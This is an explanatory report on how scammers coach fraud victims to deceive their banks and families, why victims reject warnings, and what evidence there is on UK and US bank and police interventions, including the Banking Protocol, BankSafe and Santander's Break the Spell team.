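Asking customers directly whether they have been coached takes little effort and is worth doing, but staff can easily misread the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank stops 1,000 payments, 50 of which are going to scammers, and staff ask every customer whether anyone told them what to say. Five of the 50 victims say yes, which is strong evidence of a scam and allows the bank to help them. The other 45 victims say no, as do all 950 genuine customers. Victims make up 4.5 per cent of those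 who say no, compared with 5 per cent of everyone asked, so a no should hardly reassure the bank.

The question may also help a customer recognise the scam if she had not realised that an instruction to lie is a warning sign. But in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5777407*, Bank of Scotland said it had told a customer that anyone asking him to lie was probably a scammer, and he still went ahead.

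Ordinary questions are more likely to uncover a scam when the customer hasn't been coached. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5314565*, a NatWest customer's messages with his scammer contained no sign that anyone had told him to lie, and the ombudsman concluded that a phone call would have revealed the truth. All this evidence comes from individual cases, though. Neither the FCA nor the ombudsman compared how similar customers responded to different forms of question, so the view that open or direct questions work better rests on judgement.

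### What relatives hear

The cover stories that relatives hear are harder to document than those told to banks, because banks record their calls and families don't. In the published cases, scammers often avoid the need for a cover story by getting victims to tell their relatives nothing. Aliyah's scammer realised that somebody was in the room with her and said the matter was private, so she asked her sister to leave. Remi, another of the Which? interviewees, believed that an investment was open to only ten people and saw no reason to tell his family or friends. Bella's vague payment reference would have hidden the payment's purpose from both the bank and any relative who read her statement.

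Victims find it hard to stay silent when they need their family's money. In a quarter of the cases in the FCA's review, scammers pushed victims to raise funds by taking out loans, borrowing from friends and family, or selling assets. A victim who borrows from a brother has to give him a reason, and a cover story that satisfied a bank, such as a builder's bill, would probably satisfy him too.

A relative can ask to read the messages, which a bank may find awkward to do. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6141024* concerns Mr B, who moved £331,550 out of his Santander account in 17 payments. Santander said it had blocked and queried some of them. Mr B realised it was a scam only after he had run out of money, the scammer had kept demanding more, and he had shown the correspondence to his son. Running out of money probably made him readier to listen, but his son could also read what the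 scammer had written, which a cover story could not change.

### How much coaching is there?

ANZ describes a "troubling rise" in coaching, and Regional Australia Bank's *Are you being coached?* refers to a growing number of cases, but neither gives a figure. Both claims are staff impressions, and staff who have just learned to look for coaching will notice more of it.

The closest figure to a measured rate of coaching comes from an FCA review of 60 confirmed romance frauds at six firms. In 42 per cent of them, or about 25 cases, the victims misled their bank about the payment, often under the fraudster's influence. Some claimed to have met the fraudster in person. The figure may include victims who lied out of embarrassment without being coached, and it may miss some coached victims whom the bank never questioned. The review also left out frauds that banks had prevented, including any in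 which the bank did not believe a coached story.

### Does lying to the bank cost the victim a refund?

Lying to his bank, Co-op, as the scammer had told him to, cost Mr A his refund. His payments came under an older voluntary code, which allowed a bank to refuse a refund if the customer had no reasonable basis for believing the scammer. The ombudsman thought the instruction to lie should itself have worried him. He could still have recovered half if Co-op had fallen short of its own duties, but the ombudsman decided the bank had done what it could with the false information he gave it.

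A customer's dishonesty can also reduce a refund without eliminating it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5910472*, the ombudsman accepted a 50 per cent reduction, partly because the customer had not answered Co-op's questions honestly. Under this approach, the more thoroughly a scammer has coached a customer, the easier it is for the bank to argue that better questions would have made no difference.

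The rules that took effect on 7 October 2024 treat the lie differently. Banks must now refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud within the UK, up to £85,000. They can refuse a customer who has acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023) interprets as a "significant degree of carelessness". The carelessness has to concern one of four duties:

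- to take account of specific warnings from the bank or the authorities;
- to report the scam promptly;
- to answer reasonable requests for information about the claim;
- to agree to a police report.

A victim doesn't lose the refund just for lying to the bank. Telling the truth before the payment isn't one of the four requirements, and banks may not add it through their terms and conditions.

A lie can still matter under the first duty if the customer tells it to get past a clear warning. But the bank has to prove gross negligence. It must tailor its warning to the customer and payment, state in it how likely a scam is, and consider whether the customer was "in thrall of a scammer". Successful coaching makes gross negligence harder to prove. A bank that believes the story about the builder has no reason to tell its customer that the payment is probably fraudulent, so it will struggle to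 show later that he disregarded such a warning. The bank also cannot use the exception if vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to protect himself, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023).

The ombudsman's investigators, who give a first opinion on each complaint, have reached different conclusions about whether a firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who did not follow its warnings. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5749988*, an investigator thought NatWest could refuse a woman for this reason. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937*, the payment firm Zempler made a similar argument, but an investigator found no gross negligence. Refusals on this ground are uncommon, at about 1,700 claims, or 2 per cent, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026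 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026).

More victims may lose out because of the scheme's exclusions. It doesn't cover international payments, cash, cheques or transfers to an account that the customer controls, according to an information sheet from the Payment Systems Regulator. Ms L's transfers from Co-op all went to accounts in her own name, so the scheme wouldn't cover them even today. The regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* summarises an independent review by Frontier Economics, which found that the reimbursement rate had risen from 54 to 65 per cent for all claims and was 97 per cent for claims within the scheme. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator plans a formal consultation in December 2026, after the review found that outcomes for victims remained inconsistent.

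## Why do people who are being manipulated reject warnings?

Coaching hides a scam from outsiders, but some victims keep paying even after an outsider has recognised it and warned them, as Mandy did when her friends objected to Avery. Two programmes in which officials contacted large numbers of people who were still sending money suggest that refusal is less common than such cases make it seem. It can look like the normal response to a warning partly because families and police spend so much time on the people they can't persuade.

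### How many people stop when officials tell them

The Conversation's *How to tackle cyber crime before people even know they're a victim* describes Project Sunbird, which the police and the consumer protection agency in Western Australia started in 2012. Police screen records of money going to five West African countries (Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo and Sierra Leone) and pick out senders who look like fraud victims. The agency writes to them, asking them to stop sending money and offering to talk. Anyone who continues gets a second letter with more detail and a fact sheet.

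Between March 2013 and July 2014 the project sent 1,969 first letters. About 66 per cent of recipients stopped sending money and another 14 per cent sent less, judging by their transfers in the three months before and the three months after the month of the letter. Of those who kept sending money and received a second letter, 44 per cent stopped and 33 per cent sent less. If everyone who kept sending money after the first letter had received a second and responded at that rate, about 81 per cent of all recipients would have stopped after at most two letters.

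Later results were similar. *Scam Review 15*, from the state's scam-warning service, WA ScamNet, gives a stop rate of 72 per cent for 2014–15, up from 64 per cent a year earlier. The latest total, apparently from about 2016, is 6,111 letters since 2013, of which 69 per cent, or about 4,200, were first contacts. The Conversation reports that many recipients did not know they were dealing with a fraudster and that others already had suspicions, but it does not give numbers for either group.

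Without a control group, it is hard to say how many people the letters stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 recipients would have stopped within three months anyway. The first letter would then account for 26 of the 66 who stopped, or 43 per cent of the 60 who would otherwise have carried on. That would still be a good result for the price of a stamp, but it is well below 66 per cent.

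The police were also watching only five countries. The QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre warned that scammers were starting to ask for money to be sent elsewhere, including to Asia, so some people counted as having stopped may only have changed the destination. The rise from 64 to 72 per cent could therefore reflect better letters or more scammers switching countries. Refusals could be overcounted too. Scamwatch, the national consumer regulator's scam service, reported that about 60 per cent of people stopped for at least six weeks after a similar mailing of almost 1,500 letters in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, but cautioned that some recipients might not be victims. Someone sending money to a real cousin in Lagos would be right to ignore the letter, but would be counted as refusing the warning.

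In the American programme Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, the FBI and the Secret Service look for people who are being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams and contact them directly. According to WMAR, agents email victims and then phone them, and one agent who had contacted about 60 victims had even rung people at work. By March 2026 the operation had notified 8,935 victims, 77 per cent of whom did not know they were being scammed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. The department estimated that the victims would otherwise have sent another $562.7 million, about $63,000 each.

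The newest figures come from the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), in which the FBI's director claims that a campaign called Operation Blackout delivered more than 11,000 direct warnings and prevented over $690 million in losses. The campaign may include warnings from outside Level Up.

None of these American figures measures the share of victims who stopped paying after a warning. Texas Border Business describes three people who stopped investing after the FBI called, including one who had been about to invest another $1 million. A few savings of that size would pull the average far above what a typical victim kept. Fox 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that victims don't always cut off contact with scammers, even after reporting them.

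The 77 per cent figure shows that most of these victims had not knowingly chosen to go on with a fraud, but they may still have been warned. Jackie Crenshaw would have counted as unaware for most of her year with "Brandon", although friends had told her outright that he was a scammer.

### Five explanations for refusal

Even on the more favourable Sunbird figures, more than a quarter of recipients kept sending money after getting a warning letter. Psychologists explain this persistence in several ways, which lead to different predictions about who will reject a warning and what might help.

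| Explanation | Who should resist most | What should make a warning easier to accept |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens a valued relationship | People who are attached to the manipulator, even if they have paid little | Other company that will still be there afterwards |
| Accepting it means admitting a loss | People who have paid the most, or defended the decision to others | A way to stop without humiliation |
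| Pressure provokes resistance | People who have faced orders or ultimatums | Leaving the decision with them |
| The manipulator forecast the warning | People who hear exactly the objection they were told to expect | A source or a fact that the manipulator didn't foresee |
| Earlier false alarms made warnings cheap | People who have sat through many mistaken warnings | Fewer and more specific warnings |

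Several of these could be true of the same person. The experiments behind them also come almost entirely from outside fraud.

People in love can be quick to explain away a partner's faults. In *Seeing Virtues in Faults* (1993), Sandra Murray and John Holmes led people in dating relationships to describe their partners as rarely starting disagreements, then told some of them that couples need open disagreement to become close. Those participants changed their accounts to protect the relationship, describing partners who were more willing to argue than the control group's were. However, these partners were real and the fault was minor, so the finding may not apply to someone whose fiancé doesn't exist.

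The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by randomly giving some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those with a discount. The difference had largely disappeared by the second half. If the effect operates in fraud, people who have sent more money should be less likely to stop after a letter. The police could check this in the Sunbird records, which contain both the amounts and the outcomes.

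Shame may be a bigger reason for rejecting warnings than the money itself. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves, and less when someone else had chosen it. David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Claude Steele (2000) tested whether people take bad news better when they feel secure about themselves. They had women read about a supposed health risk from caffeine, and coffee drinkers were more willing to accept the information if they had first written about a value that mattered to them. Later reviews of such exercises found small average effects. Sunbird's fact sheet, WA ScamNet's *Help for victims of consumer fraud*, offers similar reassurance in plainer terms: "Don't feel embarrassed. It is not your fault and you are not alone."

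Reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom that somebody seems to be taking away. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders demonstrated it in *American Graffiti* (1976) by putting signs in university toilets. A stern prohibition from the chief of campus security attracted more graffiti than a polite request from a minor official. Families often fear that criticising a boyfriend will likewise push a woman closer to him, and a 1972 study did report that couples grew more in love when their parents interfered. H. Colleen Sinclair and colleagues couldn't replicate that finding with 396 people in *Revisiting the Romeo and Juliet Effect* (2014). They found that disapproval went with poorer relationships. Both studies were surveys rather than experiments, so they can't show what effect disapproval has. Still, a sister who calmly says that she distrusts a man probably isn't making the relationship stronger,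 though an ultimatum may be riskier.

There is good experimental evidence that forecasting a warning weakens it. William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) had students read attacks on beliefs they had never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth. Agreement on a 15-point scale averaged 12.6 without an attack, 6.6 after one, and 10.3 among students who had read some objections and replies to them before the attack. Psychologists now use this technique, called inoculation, to protect people against misinformation. A scammer who tells a target to expect objections from the bank uses it to protect his story, so the objections barely change how likely she thinks it is that he is honest. Warnings from friends and banks are easy to forecast. A letter from the Western Australian police is harder to forecast, which may be part of why so many people acted on one.

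The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from studies of weather warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. In a laboratory task about salting icy roads, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) found that people followed advice less when it was very often wrong, but that slightly reducing the errors made little difference. If bank customers respond in the same way, removing a few unnecessary warnings won't help much when most of the rest still appear on genuine payments.

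### When disproof doesn't work, and whether that happened in 1954

Some people are said to keep believing even after events have proved them wrong, and a warning is weaker evidence than that. The classic source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. With paid observers, they joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer just before it. When neither came, Martin announced that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then set out to win converts.

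Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief alongside facts that contradict it. People who have sacrificed a lot for a belief, and who have fellow believers to support them, can relieve the discomfort by recruiting others, because each convert seems to confirm the belief. If the same applies to fraud, losing their savings could make victims more loyal to the fraudster. This is a much stronger claim than saying that losses make victims less willing to hear warnings.

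Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, argues from Festinger's newly unsealed papers that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. On his account, the group's recruiting was well under way before the prophecy failed; afterwards Martin recanted, recruiting stopped, and the group soon dissolved. The book says that none of the more than fifty people who received an announcement in August 1954 published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots. The book treats this as part of a quiet period, but presents the hour and a half she spent with an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as energetic recruiting.

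Riecken's part is more damaging. He encouraged the group to revere him as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he pressed members to admit that the prophecy was wrong, walked out, and begged Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over these beliefs, to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken then returned to the house and declared his own doubts gone, and Martin cheered up and wrote the message that explained the missing flood. According to Festinger's theory, a disproved belief needs social support to survive, and Riecken, one of the researchers, was supplying that support.

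Laughead was trying to comfort someone he looked up to, so his words are poor evidence of what he would have concluded on his own, though he still sounds like a man who had given up too much to back out.

Kelly also cites studies of other groups, including a Pentecostal group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions did not produce a burst of recruiting. He adds that reviews claiming that most groups survive such failures suffer from survivorship bias, because the groups that collapsed are harder to find. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, quoted in SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025), reports that not everyone accepts that Kelly has overturned the older research. Dissonance theory also has a large experimental literature, but that has run into difficulty too. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a 39-laboratory replication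 of one of the theory's standard experiments, in which people write an essay against their own views. The theory predicts that participants who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than those without a choice, but they did not.

If Kelly is right, the 1954 group gives third parties little reason to fear that clear disproof will deepen a person's belief. However, some of Martin's followers did stay among people who believed in flying saucers and psychic messages. A relative may see something similar after a fraud, when the victim gives up one scammer but is still open to the next.

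### Does it matter who gives the warning, and how?

Families of cult members have long argued over whether to confront the person or ask questions. The best comparison of the two approaches comes from treatment for heavy drinking. In a trial by William Miller, Gayle Benefield and Scott Tonigan (1993), 42 problem drinkers received feedback on their drinking from a counsellor who either confronted them or mostly listened and drew out their own concerns. Confrontation produced more arguing and denial in the session. The two groups later drank about the same amount, but across both groups, clients whose counsellors had confronted them more were drinking more a year later. Some of this link could be due to clients' denial prompting counsellors to confront them.

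Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2020) tested a similar choice in political canvassing. Canvassers who listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters reduced prejudice for months, while those who offered only arguments had no detectable effect. A short conversation with a stranger can therefore change minds on a sensitive subject, though this may not hold when a manipulator is texting the person many times a day.

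Experimenters have tested warnings about fraud itself, but only before a scammer had gained the person's trust. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (2014), Susanne Scheibe and colleagues tested phone warnings on past fraud victims. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer called them with a mock scam. Those who had been warned were less likely to accept the offer outright, even if the warning had described a different scam. Warning people about the same scam led to more outright refusals, but this warning had lost some of its effect by the fourth week. The results show that past victims can use a stranger's advice, but the experiment did not test whether they would take it over the word of someone they love.

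Nobody seems to have compared a stranger's warning with a relative's in an ongoing fraud. Project Sunbird's letters may unintentionally lead to both. According to WA ScamNet, the first letter is addressed to "the Householder" and only the second names the person sending money, so a husband or daughter may well open the first. Some of the people who stopped sending money may have done so because a relative then talked to them, and the project's figures can't separate that effect from the letter's own.

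A sensible person should doubt an unexpected call from the FBI, because scammers also pose as police. The Justice Department announcement that reports on Level Up also describes scam workers in Cambodia who posed as New York police detectives. Agents give people a way to check their identity, according to TribLive's *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*. They also need to prepare for what happens if the person believes the warning. By March 2026, Level Up had referred 93 victims for suicide intervention, and two people who received Sunbird letters told police that they had been close to suicide before the letter came.

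The only sizeable evidence on repeated contact comes from the second Sunbird letter. After receiving it, 44 per cent of recipients stopped. This was a smaller share than after the first letter, as expected, because the people who were easiest to persuade had already dropped out. The result suggests that one refusal is often not final, although again some would have stopped anyway. Crenshaw, for example, hung up on the detective but then went to check her investments.

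For people who keep paying after a warning, Sunbird's staff hold one-to-one "proof it's a scam" sessions, and detectives visit homes. Officers told Community News' *Scammers target vulnerable* that these visits feel like telling someone that a loved one has died. Santander also has a specialist team for customers who won't accept a warning. No published comparison shows whether a visit works better than another letter, but police could run one without withholding help from anybody. SBS's *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* describes detectives preparing to visit 20 suspected victims in one remote town. Since detectives can't visit everyone in the same week, they could draw lots for the order of visits and send a letter to those still waiting. Within months, they could check transfer records to see in which group more people had stopped paying.

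## How well do bank staff stop scams in progress?

Bank staff can sometimes step in before a fraud victim loses any money, whereas some has usually gone by the time a detective visits the victim at home. Individual cases leave little doubt that staff stop some frauds, but it is much harder to tell what share they stop, or how many customers go home and pay anyway. Staff get fewer chances to step in than they used to. In 2025, victims made only about 1 per cent of Britain's recorded fraudulent transfers in a branch, although these made up 6 per cent of the money lost.

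### The Banking Protocol

The Banking Protocol is a British scheme that brings police to a bank branch while the customer is still there. The trade body UK Finance launched it with local police and National Trading Standards, a consumer protection agency. The scheme trains staff in banks, building societies, credit unions and Post Offices (UK Finance, *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, 2026).

A clerk notices a warning sign, such as an unusually large withdrawal or a customer who seems under pressure. The clerk asks what the money is for and how the request came about. If the answers suggest fraud, staff make an emergency call to the police, who come to the branch to talk to the customer and investigate.

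In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their guttering returned to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police, who stopped the van and arrested both occupants on suspicion of fraud. The customers said the company had cold-called them, been very pushy and not given them a contract.

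A police officer can sometimes persuade a customer who distrusts the bank. Mr A's scammer had blamed someone inside the Co-operative Bank, so he might have found a uniformed officer harder to dismiss than the bank's staff. Police can also catch an offender who is nearby, but this is uncommon. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025, or about one arrest for every 88 calls, compared with roughly one for every 45 in earlier years. Perhaps more offenders now work online or from abroad and don't need to be nearby.

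### What the £58.8 million includes

UK Finance credits the Banking Protocol with preventing £58.8 million of theft in 2025, or about £4,900 per call. It puts the total since the scheme's launch at £433 million from more than 81,000 calls, or about £5,300 per call. If half of the 2025 calls were false alarms, the average amount saved per real fraud that year would be about £9,800.

Like any total of prevented losses, the recorded saving can be too high, because some of these customers may have paid later or may never have been dealing with a fraudster. It can also be too low, because an officer who ends an investment scam early may save the customer several later payments. The average investment scam in the 2025 figures cost £14,900.

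British victims lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, including £35.8 million that they transferred in branches. Neither loss can be combined with the £58.8 million that staff stopped to calculate a success rate, because the amounts don't cover the same frauds. The result would be 9 per cent using all APP losses and 62 per cent using only branch transfers. Only bank transfers count as APP fraud, but branch staff can also call the police about a cash withdrawal or a card payment. The roofers took their first £16,000 by card, so it would be missing from the APP total, but the £15,000 that staff stopped probably counts towards the Protocol's savings. The APP total also includes hundreds of thousands of payments that victims made on their phones, which branch staff could not have stopped.

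A much larger figure, £1.68 billion of prevented fraud, has even less to do with clerks. All of it was unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses someone's card or account without permission. Cards accounted for £1.33 billion, online, mobile and telephone banking for £240 million, and cheques for £107 million. Banks can block a stolen card without persuading anyone, whereas a romance scam victim is trying to make the payment herself and may argue if the bank tries to stop it. UK Finance gives no matching total for prevented APP fraud.

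### BankSafe, and what its trial measured

BankSafe is a free online course that AARP offers to staff at American banks and credit unions. Trainees play a bank teller in videos based on real cases. They pick out warning signs, decide what to do, and see how much of the customer's money they could have saved.

India Pitts, a bank manager who had taken the course, used it when a woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash at a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio. The woman said it was to buy her husband a boat, and turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. Pitts took her into a private office, where she couldn't give any details about the boat. After 20 minutes of conversation, it began to emerge that a man posing as a sheriff had told her she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she put $15,000 into a cryptocurrency machine at a local store.

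Pitts asked why the police would want the money paid that way. She put the woman in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, and asked her to fetch her phone from her car, where the fraudster had been waiting on the line for 40 minutes. The woman lost nothing, but she was fully convinced it was a fraud only after officers at the police station confirmed there was no warrant for her arrest. It was a quick fraud, though, by callers she had first dealt with that day.

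AARP tested its BankSafe training course in a six-month pilot in 2018. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared employees who had taken the course with others who had not. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), the trained employees saved customers an average of $865 each, and the others saved them $70.

The pilot involved 1,816 employees of 82 institutions in 11 states. The 1,816 almost certainly includes both the trained group and the comparison group, although CUInsight's *Completing BankSafe training saves consumers, FIs nearly $1M* reports that all of them completed the course. The trained group saved $900,915 and the comparison group $54,384. Dividing these totals by each group's average savings per employee gives about 1,041 trained employees and 777 others, or 1,818 altogether, which matches 1,816 allowing for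 rounding.

It is less clear how the comparison group was formed or what training its members had received. AARP describes a control group that hadn't taken the BankSafe course in one account, but compares BankSafe with "other forms of training" in another. Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) reports that the difference held whatever earlier training employees had received. The comparison group therefore probably included some people who had taken other courses and some who had taken none.

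None of these accounts mentions assigning employees to the training at random. According to AARP's *The BankSafe Journey*, the organisation recruited nearly 100 banks and credit unions to put the training in place. If managers then chose who took it, they may have picked their keenest tellers, or those who served the most older customers, and these tellers might have saved more money than their colleagues even without the training. Virginia Tech also lists BankSafe's director as a co-author of the evaluation, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

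A single case could account for much of the difference in savings. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the pilot's results a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If that sum is part of the trained group's $900,915, removing it leaves $400,915, or about $385 per trained employee. This is still five and a half times the comparison group's $70, but less than half the advertised difference.

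One customer's choice of branch could have reversed AARP's finding. If the same customer had gone to an untrained teller who also stopped the payment, the comparison group's average would have been about $713, against $385 for the trained group.

One large payment has less effect on the number of suspected cases that staff reported. Trained employees reported more than four times as many as the others, but the course taught them to report, and some of the extra reports may have been mistaken. The trained employees' scores on a test of knowledge about exploitation improved by 133 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the other group. The other group's improvement suggests that taking part raised scores somewhat even without the course, perhaps because people had seen the test before.

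Most of the exploitation that BankSafe staff stopped also differed from a romance scam. Next Avenue reports that the suspected culprit was a member of the customer's family in 70 per cent of the cases where staff saved money. A teller who notices a grandson emptying an account may not have to persuade the victim that somebody she loves doesn't exist. The average victim had less than $20,000 in her account, so the $500,000 case was unusual.

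AARP estimates that BankSafe saved $133 million in 2025, but it based the estimate partly on the Virginia Tech study, so any flaw in the pilot also affects this figure. The pilot makes it likely that the course helps, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

### Do trained staff get better at spotting fraud, or just more suspicious?

A bank can catch more frauds by teaching staff to recognise them or to question more people. Psychologists separate these two effects using signal detection theory, which measures how well people can tell real cases from false ones and how much evidence they need before they raise the alarm. BankSafe's fourfold increase in reports could have come from better recognition or from a greater readiness to question customers.

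Many bank staff had already suspected financial abuse before the BankSafe results appeared. In *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019) surveyed 898 employees of five Irish banks and found that 66.5 per cent had suspected that a customer was being financially abused. The survey can't show how often they were right, but it suggests that many tellers already believe exploitation happens, and that training might do more good by giving them the confidence to ask follow-up questions.

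In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 154 trainees in health and social care to a training group of 78 or a control group of 76, so it was clear who received the training, unlike in the BankSafe pilot. Both groups judged sets of case descriptions online. Between the first and second tests, the training group received an explanation, in words and diagrams, of how experts would use the facts of a case to identify abuse.

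*Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, a signal detection analysis of the same trial, found that the training helped. The researchers had scored the trainees partly on how closely their judgements matched the experts' ratings. This is fair evidence that a short lesson can improve judgement in a test. A bank could run the same experiment with tellers, but it would still need to find out whether they can dissuade a customer who is determined to pay.

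### Santander's Break the Spell team

Santander UK has a specialist team, Break the Spell, for customers who won't accept a warning. It started work in 2021 and is based in Liverpool. The team has 23 members, according to the Guardian. Romance scams are the team's most common type of case, according to Santander's *Don’t let scammers break your heart and your bank* (2024).

A case usually reaches the team because a payment has raised warning signs or a branch has referred the customer. According to The Independent's *Team breaking scams ‘spell’ stops £3.5m going to criminals* (2025), some customers have already begun to doubt the story by the time the team contacts them, because the bank's first call gave them time to think, while others need more calls or a meeting at a branch. Staff build trust with customers and get them to explain what the scammer has told them. While explaining, customers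 may notice a problem for themselves, such as that the man they expected to meet never turned up.

Once a customer accepts that it's a scam, staff stop the payment and discuss what help she needs. They may refer her to the charity Citizens Advice or to the Samaritans, who run a crisis helpline. A new phone number can also stop the scammer from getting back in touch.

The team can resolve some cases within a day or a week, but the hardest take months. One customer, Derek, was trying to send £10,000 to scammers. He listened to Hayley, a member of the team, and agreed that what she described could be danger signs, but then rated his confidence that he was dealing with decent people at ten out of ten. He accepted that it was a scam only after another six weeks, a police visit and three hours of phone calls. He had to say so aloud before the bank could lift its freeze.

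Derek's case shows how much the team depends on the freeze. Hayley's arguments hadn't persuaded him at first, but the money was still there six weeks later. Requiring him to say that he knew it was a scam provides limited reassurance, because any customer who wants to use their account again has a reason to say it whether or not they believe it. To find out, staff would need to look at what the customer does with their money over the next few months.

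Santander says the team saved £13.7 million from its launch in 2021 to the end of 2023, including £5.2 million in 2023. It saved another £3.5 million in the first half of 2025. If it still had 23 staff, that was about £150,000 per person in six months, almost certainly more than it cost to employ them. Even if half of the customers it helped would have backed out anyway, the team was probably worth the money.

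The £3.5 million that the team stopped was equal to only about a tenth of what Santander's customers lost over the same six months. Santander (2025) reported more than £18 million stolen in the first quarter of that year, and its next quarterly report (2025) added more than £15 million for the second. But purchase scams, such as fake concert tickets, made up more than half of the money stolen in each quarter, and their victims rarely need months of persuasion. The team's savings were equal to about a fifth or more of the remaining losses.

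### The payments that no clerk sees

The Banking Protocol relies on a clerk seeing the customer in person, but few victims of fraud now pay that way. The shares and averages below are calculated from UK Finance's 2025 totals for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which it breaks down by how victims paid.

| How the victim paid | Payments | Share of payments | Amount lost | Share of losses | Average payment |
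|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile banking | 410,417 | 79.0% | £301.8m | 52.4% | £735 |
| Internet banking | 100,083 | 19.3% | £218.5m | 37.9% | £2,183 |
| Branch | 5,289 | 1.0% | £35.8m | 6.2% | £6,769 |
| Telephone banking | 3,644 | 0.7% | £20.3m | 3.5% | £5,571 |

In 2020 victims made 8,968 fraudulent payments in branches, so the number fell by about 41 per cent in five years. Over the same period mobile payments rose from 116,157 to 410,417, and the money lost through them tripled. Better questioning by branch staff may have helped reduce the branch figure, since the table leaves out any payment they stopped, but people have also moved much of their banking to their phones. Separating the two effects would require a count of all branch payments, including genuine ones.

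An app payment can still reach bank staff if the bank's software flags it, as it did with both of Mr A's payments, but it is hard to choose which payments to flag. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each in 2025, more than any other type, and the average payment was about £640. A woman sending £640 to someone she has paid eight times before looks much like a woman helping her son with his rent. In a branch, a clerk might at least notice that she was upset.

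Losses to scams in which the victim meant to pay somebody else, such as her solicitor or a utility company, have fallen. Losses to people posing as the police or bank staff dropped from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance attributes much of the drop to publicity and to warnings during the payment process. But losses to romance and investment scams both reached record highs, and together made up 45 per cent of all APP losses. The victim of a long investment scam is paying the person she intends to pay, so a check on the recipient's name won't help. Some of the 2025 increase may be due to older frauds, because the statistics record a loss only when the fraud comes to light, which can take years.

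### Honest customers who have to wait

Stopping more payments also means delaying more genuine ones. An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose 100,000 customers ask a bank's branches for unusually large payments, and 200 of them are being defrauded. If staff question 80 per cent of the victims and only 2 per cent of everyone else, they question 160 victims and 1,996 other customers. About 93 per cent of the people they question are therefore not being defrauded.

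Most of those people lose a few minutes and feel some irritation. Being held at the counter until a police officer arrives is more serious, and a delay that doesn't matter to somebody buying a sofa could be costly for somebody completing a house purchase. The Banking Protocol therefore starts with a conversation, which is less disruptive. If the conversation clears 95 per cent of the honest customers in the example, only about 100 of them will meet a police officer. But coaching can also help victims get through the conversation.

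The published results of the three programmes don't include a false-alarm rate. It can't be calculated from the 136 arrests, because a call can be justified even when the fraudster is far away and no arrest follows. The results also don't show how much customers lost after staff stopped them. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025), in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud*, say there is "very little research on what works" to protect older people from fraud. They announce research by DeLiema on whether temporary account holds protect people from continued exploitation and how the holds affect victims. Those outcomes are a better measure of whether an intervention worked than the total of stopped payments.

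### When a stopped customer pays another way

A determined customer can still pay by using an app instead of the counter, trying a second bank, or taking out cash. The woman in Ohio was going to feed banknotes into a machine, where no teller could question her. Scammers who know that a bank's staff ask hard questions can tell the next victim to start somewhere else.

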